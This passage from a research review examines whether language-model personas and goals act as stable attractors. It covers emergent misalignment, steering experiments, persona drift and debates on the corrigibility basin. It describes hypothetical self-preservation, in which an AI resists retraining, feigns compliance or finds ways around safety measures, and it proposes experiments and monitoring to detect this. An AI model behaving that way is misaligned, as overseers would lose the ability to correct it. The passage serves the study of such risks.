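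Nadaf edited the weights in a way that should have cleared the persona directions, but the edit probably missed, since the weights it changed overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict. After the edit, about 97% of the signal still lay within the space that should have been cleared, and the same amount of steering as before produced misalignment. This was not a recovery, because there was no training after the edit to move the weights back.

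Nadaf also describes a result from Drake and Eberstadt that looks more like a restoring force. They steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the harmful persona during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Steering of the same size in a random direction lowered it. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering. If so, the force came from the fine-tuning data, which kept training the model to give harmful answers. The experiment used only one run per condition.

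### How firmly the change holds

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of benign data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. This comes close to testing whether a model returns to its earlier behaviour under neutral training. But benign answers are also what a helpful assistant would write, so training on them may push the model back rather than let it return on its own.

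Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quick the repair is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. That would have been a kind of hysteresis, in which the model's training history protected it from data that had misaligned it before.

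However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent protection was therefore mostly an artefact of the length difference. This removes the main sign of a lasting aligned state in this experiment, but the study used only one model and eight test questions, so it doesn't show that benign data never work quickly.

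In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features to produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and to bring misaligned models almost back to normal. These results show that the features control misalignment, but not whether the models would return to their original dispositions after the steering stopped.

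### The pull back towards pre-training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims more directly that models tend to revert to their behaviour from pre-training, when they learned to predict huge amounts of text. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and compares it to springs joined end to end. In its simplified theory, new data change the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small new dataset would disturb the alignment behaviour about 1,000 times as much as the pre-training behaviour.

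In one experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. The error was lower in every comparison when later versions were trained on earlier outputs. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, for example, it was 0.159, against 0.202 in the other direction. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The error also depends on how predictable the text is, so earlier versions may have written text that is easier to learn.

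In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Scores fell faster and ended lower for models trained on more safe or positive examples. The effect was stronger in larger models and after more pre-training.

The fast fall doesn't require a pull towards pre-training. Suppose each step of negative training closes 30% of the gap between the current score y and a target of 0.1:

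y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.3·(0.1 − y(t))

A model at 0.9 falls by 0.24 in the first step and a model at 0.6 falls by 0.15, because the first has further to fall. Under this rule the higher model never drops below the other, so the rule doesn't explain the crossing that Ji and colleagues observed. A simple spring without momentum doesn't explain it either, because it would also keep the two models in the same order.

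More importantly, these models moved back because the researchers trained them on opposing examples, whereas a stretched spring returns on its own when released. The results show that alignment training is easy to undo, but not that it would wear off during training on neutral data.

### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest why narrow training changes a model's behaviour so broadly. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. For example, someone who slips insecure code into a program is more likely to be malicious in general, so training a model to do this makes it more malicious in general.

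One way to formalise this is to track the odds that the character is malicious:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log( P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful) )

If the odds against a malicious character start at a million to one, and each answer is twice as likely from a malicious character as from a benign one, 20 answers make the odds about even. Another 20 answers, each twice as likely from the benign character, return the odds to a million to one. An answer that is equally likely from both characters leaves the odds unchanged.

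The account therefore explains quick arrival and quick reversal without an attractor. The formula has no term that returns the odds to an earlier value, so evidence accumulates, as inputs do along a line attractor. If misaligned models recovered under truly neutral data, the account alone would not explain it.

It also predicts that an explicit request for insecure code should prevent the wider change, because complying is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on "inoculation prompting" that found this. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the account predicts. But after 375 steps the result was the opposite, with models trained on insecure code giving misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0%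 for the educational version.

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than select a worse one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing between these explanations by training on harmful data while holding the model's other personas in place. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show that fine-tuning can select a worse character without this damage.

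Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals or whether the underlying network also has its own. If the network has its own goals, they should persist when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues did not find preferences shared across personas, but this is weak evidence against such goals because their method could detect only preferences that affect choices between tasks and that a linear probe can read.

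## What an attractor would imply for goal stability

Even if future experiments showed that a persona is a true attractor, the model's goals would be stable only if the persona determined them, its stability within a conversation extended to longer timescales, and its basin were large enough that the inputs the model receives in use didn't push it out.

### From a stable persona to stable goals

Gilg and colleagues found that changing the persona can change a model's preferences. But a stable persona would guarantee stable goals only if the same persona always had the same goals. This is doubtful, because an assistant takes many of its goals from its instructions. The same helpful persona can maximise an investment fund's profits or minimise its emissions. A stable persona might fix broad values, such as honesty, but not the goal of each task.

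Even a fixed goal may not produce consistent behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its errors would be mostly bias. In all the tasks and frontier models measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This is only weak evidence against stable goals, since a model could have the same goal in every run and fail in different ways.

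A goal that is stable within a conversation might also change during training, because changing the weights can remove the attractor, as lowering w does in the tanh example.

The size of the basin is hard to state as one number. In Kaplanski's loops, after about 40 tokens of text written to read like a natural continuation, half the runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins, though 35% of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters. Pushing half the runs out of their original cluster permanently took about ten times as much text and a loop that kept its full history. Getting half of them to stay in the particular cluster they had been pushed into took roughly 1,500 tokens. The content also mattered. With large amounts of text, 74–79% of runs left permanently when the text was varied, compared with 54–58% when it repeated the same passage. A persona that withstands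 random disturbances may therefore still be changed by text chosen for that purpose.

Disturbances can also combine. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models the log-odds that a model answers in line with a persona as

a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, and the other letters are fitted constants. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With 25 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −1, so the model matches the persona 27% of the time. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds gives only 2% without examples, but 73% with them. The fitted formula predicted the number of examples at which real models switched very accurately (r = 0.97). A safety test that tries one kind of pressure at a time could miss this.

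### How long a metastable persona would last

Random sampling disturbs a model at every token, so even a persona that nobody attacks may eventually slip away. Farid borrows a formula that Kramers derived in 1940 for a particle that random noise shakes in a landscape with two wells. If the barrier between the wells has height B and the noise has strength D, the average time to escape is roughly

C·exp(B/D)

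where C depends on the shape of the wells and on friction. The formula holds when the barrier is several times larger than the noise. Setting C to one conversation turn gives the following.

| B/D | Average time to escape | Chance of escape within 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 150 turns | 49% |
| 8 | About 3,000 turns | 3.3% |
| 10 | About 22,000 turns | 0.45% |

Weakening the barrier by a fifth, so that the ratio falls from 10 to 8, shortens the average stay more than sevenfold, and halving it shortens the stay about 150-fold. After a round of fine-tuning, a persona could therefore look almost as stable as before in short tests yet fail far more often in use. Even at a ratio of 10, a million conversations of 100 turns would include about 4,500 escapes.

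Farid measured barriers of this kind for repetition loops. The barrier is the gap between the model's scores for the repeated token and its closest competitor, and the sampling temperature is the noise. In GPT-2, the median gap grew from 0.36 in the second cycle of a loop to 3.63 in the twentieth, and the fitted curves levelled off at a median of 4.2. With only one competing token, a gap of 4.2 would keep the loop going for about 67 cycles at a temperature of 1 and about 4,400 at 0.5. If personas behaved like this, they would be easiest to correct early. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied do not support this, since the shift in the model's manner did not grow over the session.

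Nobody seems to have measured such a barrier for a persona. *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) describes a landscape with a well for each of three persona types, but the wells are part of its proposed model. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses two wells as an analogy for how a model might slip into misaligned reasoning. Farid conjectures that coherent text is metastable before it drifts.

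An experimenter could estimate the barrier by running many copies of a persona through steady, neutral conversations at several temperatures and counting how many turns each copy keeps the persona. If the average were 22,000 turns at a temperature of 0.5 and 150 at a temperature of 1, the barrier would be the natural logarithm of their ratio, about 5, divided by the difference in 1/T, which is 1. The experiment would need a lot of text, because a thousand copies running for 100 turns at the lower temperature would produce only four or five escapes. High temperatures also make text incoherent, which might change a persona score even if the character stayed the same.

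Estimating the barrier from a map of activations would be quicker than inferring it from escape times, but could be badly wrong. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two methods for grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The escape times implied an effective barrier of about 0.15, some 50 times the lowest barrier in the loss landscape, which was about 0.003.

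### Protection for good and bad characters alike

An attractor would help an honest assistant resist a manipulative user, but it would equally help a malicious persona resist a user's attempts to correct it. Akarlar's claim that hallucinations are easier to enter than to leave would be an example of an attractor stabilising unwanted behaviour, if better-controlled experiments confirmed it.

The blogger Scott Alexander addresses a similar dilemma in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, where he argues that it is important for AIs to let humans change their values. He is responding to critics who complain that safety researchers treat either outcome as a reason to worry. If a model resists attempts to change its values, the researchers call it uncorrectable, and if it doesn't, they say anyone could turn it evil.

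Developers want a character that users can't talk out of its values but that further training can change. An attractor across tokens or turns allows both, because training changes the dynamics that create it. But it would hinder corrections made through a prompt or a conversation. An attractor across training would be a more serious obstacle to correction, as would a model that worked to prevent its own retraining.

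### The corrigibility basin

In the best-known argument about basins in AI safety, Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, has a broad basin of attraction. He reasoned that most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knew these only roughly, it would know that the overseer wanted the approximation improved. Developers would then only have to get close enough for each version to help fix the next. Wei Dai quotes this argument in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* and asks whether human values have such a basin too.

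In this argument, the state is an AI's design, and each step is a revision or a new system. Christiano's basin is therefore separate from everything steering experiments measure. A model doesn't need attractors in its activations to be in the basin, and a very stable persona doesn't guarantee that it is.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) makes the main recent objection. Gillen compares AI development to designing a cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and drag, but not what a storm will do to the ship after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can fix the faults they see in an AI, but some faults may appear only after it has learned a great deal, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Training against visible bad behaviour may also hide a fault without removing its cause.

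Gillen's picture corresponds to a line attractor. Suppose an AI's design has a visible error and a hidden one, both of size 1, and each revision halves only the visible error. After seven revisions, the visible error is below 0.01 and every test looks good, but the hidden error is still 1, so the process converges on an AI that isn't corrigible.

One reader asked why an AI couldn't notice such problems as they emerged and report them while it still wanted to help. Gillen agrees that it could if the change were gradual, for example if the AI slowly came to know more than its overseer. But he expects most such changes to be abrupt, because an agent that examines a habit usually finds out immediately whether it endorses it. Another reader replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts along the way, and Gillen grants that the comparison has some merit. The main disagreement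 is about how gradual the changes would be, an empirical question that neither side can yet answer. Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail, but he bases this on imagining how various designs could go wrong, and he acknowledges that this method may exaggerate the risk.

Stuart Armstrong makes a different objection in *The limits of corrigibility*. He argues that, outside simple cases, a strongly corrigible AI has to work out what humans value, and that this need grows as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term. If so, developers still face the problem of working out human values, which the basin was meant to let them postpone.

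The writer Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Harms said that almost no empirical work has tested this proposal. A first test could train several models to be corrigible to different degrees, let each help design its successor's training data, and measure whether the differences in corrigibility shrink over several generations. The test would have to include situations the designers had never seen, because Gillen's objection is about those situations.

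### Passive return and deliberate preservation

An attractor could return a model to its earlier goals without the model planning to keep them, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A planning agent could instead keep its goals stable by predicting that changing them would make its current goals harder to achieve, and acting to prevent the change. Both look like stability, but the second is more dangerous because the agent could also find ways around safety measures.

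| Evidence | Passive return | Deliberate preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Begins after the disturbance | Can begin when the agent learns that a change is coming |
| Effect of information | Same recovery whatever the model knows about the change | Stronger when the model believes that the change would alter its goals |
| Method | Much the same each time | Changes when one route is blocked, for example from open refusal to feigned compliance |
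| What it protects | Any state in the basin, including useless habits | The goal, while habits and manner may change freely |

The effect of information is probably the easiest to test. An experimenter could give an agent a task and vary one sentence in its files, so that it says developers will retrain the agent either towards a different goal or to write shorter answers. More resistance to the first plan would suggest that the agent is deliberately protecting its goal. However, the sentence might also prompt resistance by making the situation resemble stories about rebellious AIs. Repeating the test with harmless goals and in unfamiliar settings would help to distinguish a general tendency to protect goals from imitation of those stories.

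The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed under steering look more like passive correction, since they came after the model had gone off topic, and off-topic text alone could trigger them. But those models had no advance sign of the steering, so they had no opportunity to act before it began.

### What developers should do under each hypothesis

| If the persona is | Monitoring | External stabilisation | Character training |
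|---|---|---|---|
| A true attractor | Look for large pushes and for harmful basins | A brief correction should last if it is strong enough | Get the character right first, because stability will also protect mistakes |
| Input-driven | Track what enters and leaves the context | Keep supplying the persona for as long as it matters | Train across many kinds of input, including long and emotional conversations |
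| Metastable | Estimate the rate of rare escapes from many long runs | Restart or correct before the typical escape time | Aim for a higher barrier, and measure it again after every fine-tuning |

The evidence favours the view that personas assigned through a prompt need continued support. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports 1,200 conversations in which models played a student with ADHD. Judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Each repetition or reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. When the software repeated the description on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a repetition and fell by an average of 5.2 over the others,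 although the second figure includes the steep early decline.

If the assigned persona were an attractor, it should have lasted longer after a correction restored it. The decline fits input-driven stability, but it also fits a default persona that pulls the model back, so the result provides little evidence about how stable the default is.

The same experiment suggests that monitoring is more useful for choosing what to correct than when to correct it. Intervening once the score had drifted past a threshold worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The largest improvement, an 87% slower decline, came when a second model used the scores to write instructions about the behaviours that had faded. Activation capping makes a similar correction inside the model, and it too has to keep running if the persona is input-driven.

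A monitor might also give advance warning that a basin is disappearing. Farid suggests checking whether recovery slows before sudden changes in training, and the strong tanh rule shows why it might. For a state near −0.96 with no outside input, 17% of a small push remains after each step. That share rises to 48% when the input reaches 0.4 and to 71% at 0.5, shortly before the state jumps at 0.53. A developer could apply small, harmless pushes to copies of a running conversation and look for slower recovery. This would not predict escapes caused by chance, because noise can carry a state over a barrier that has not changed.
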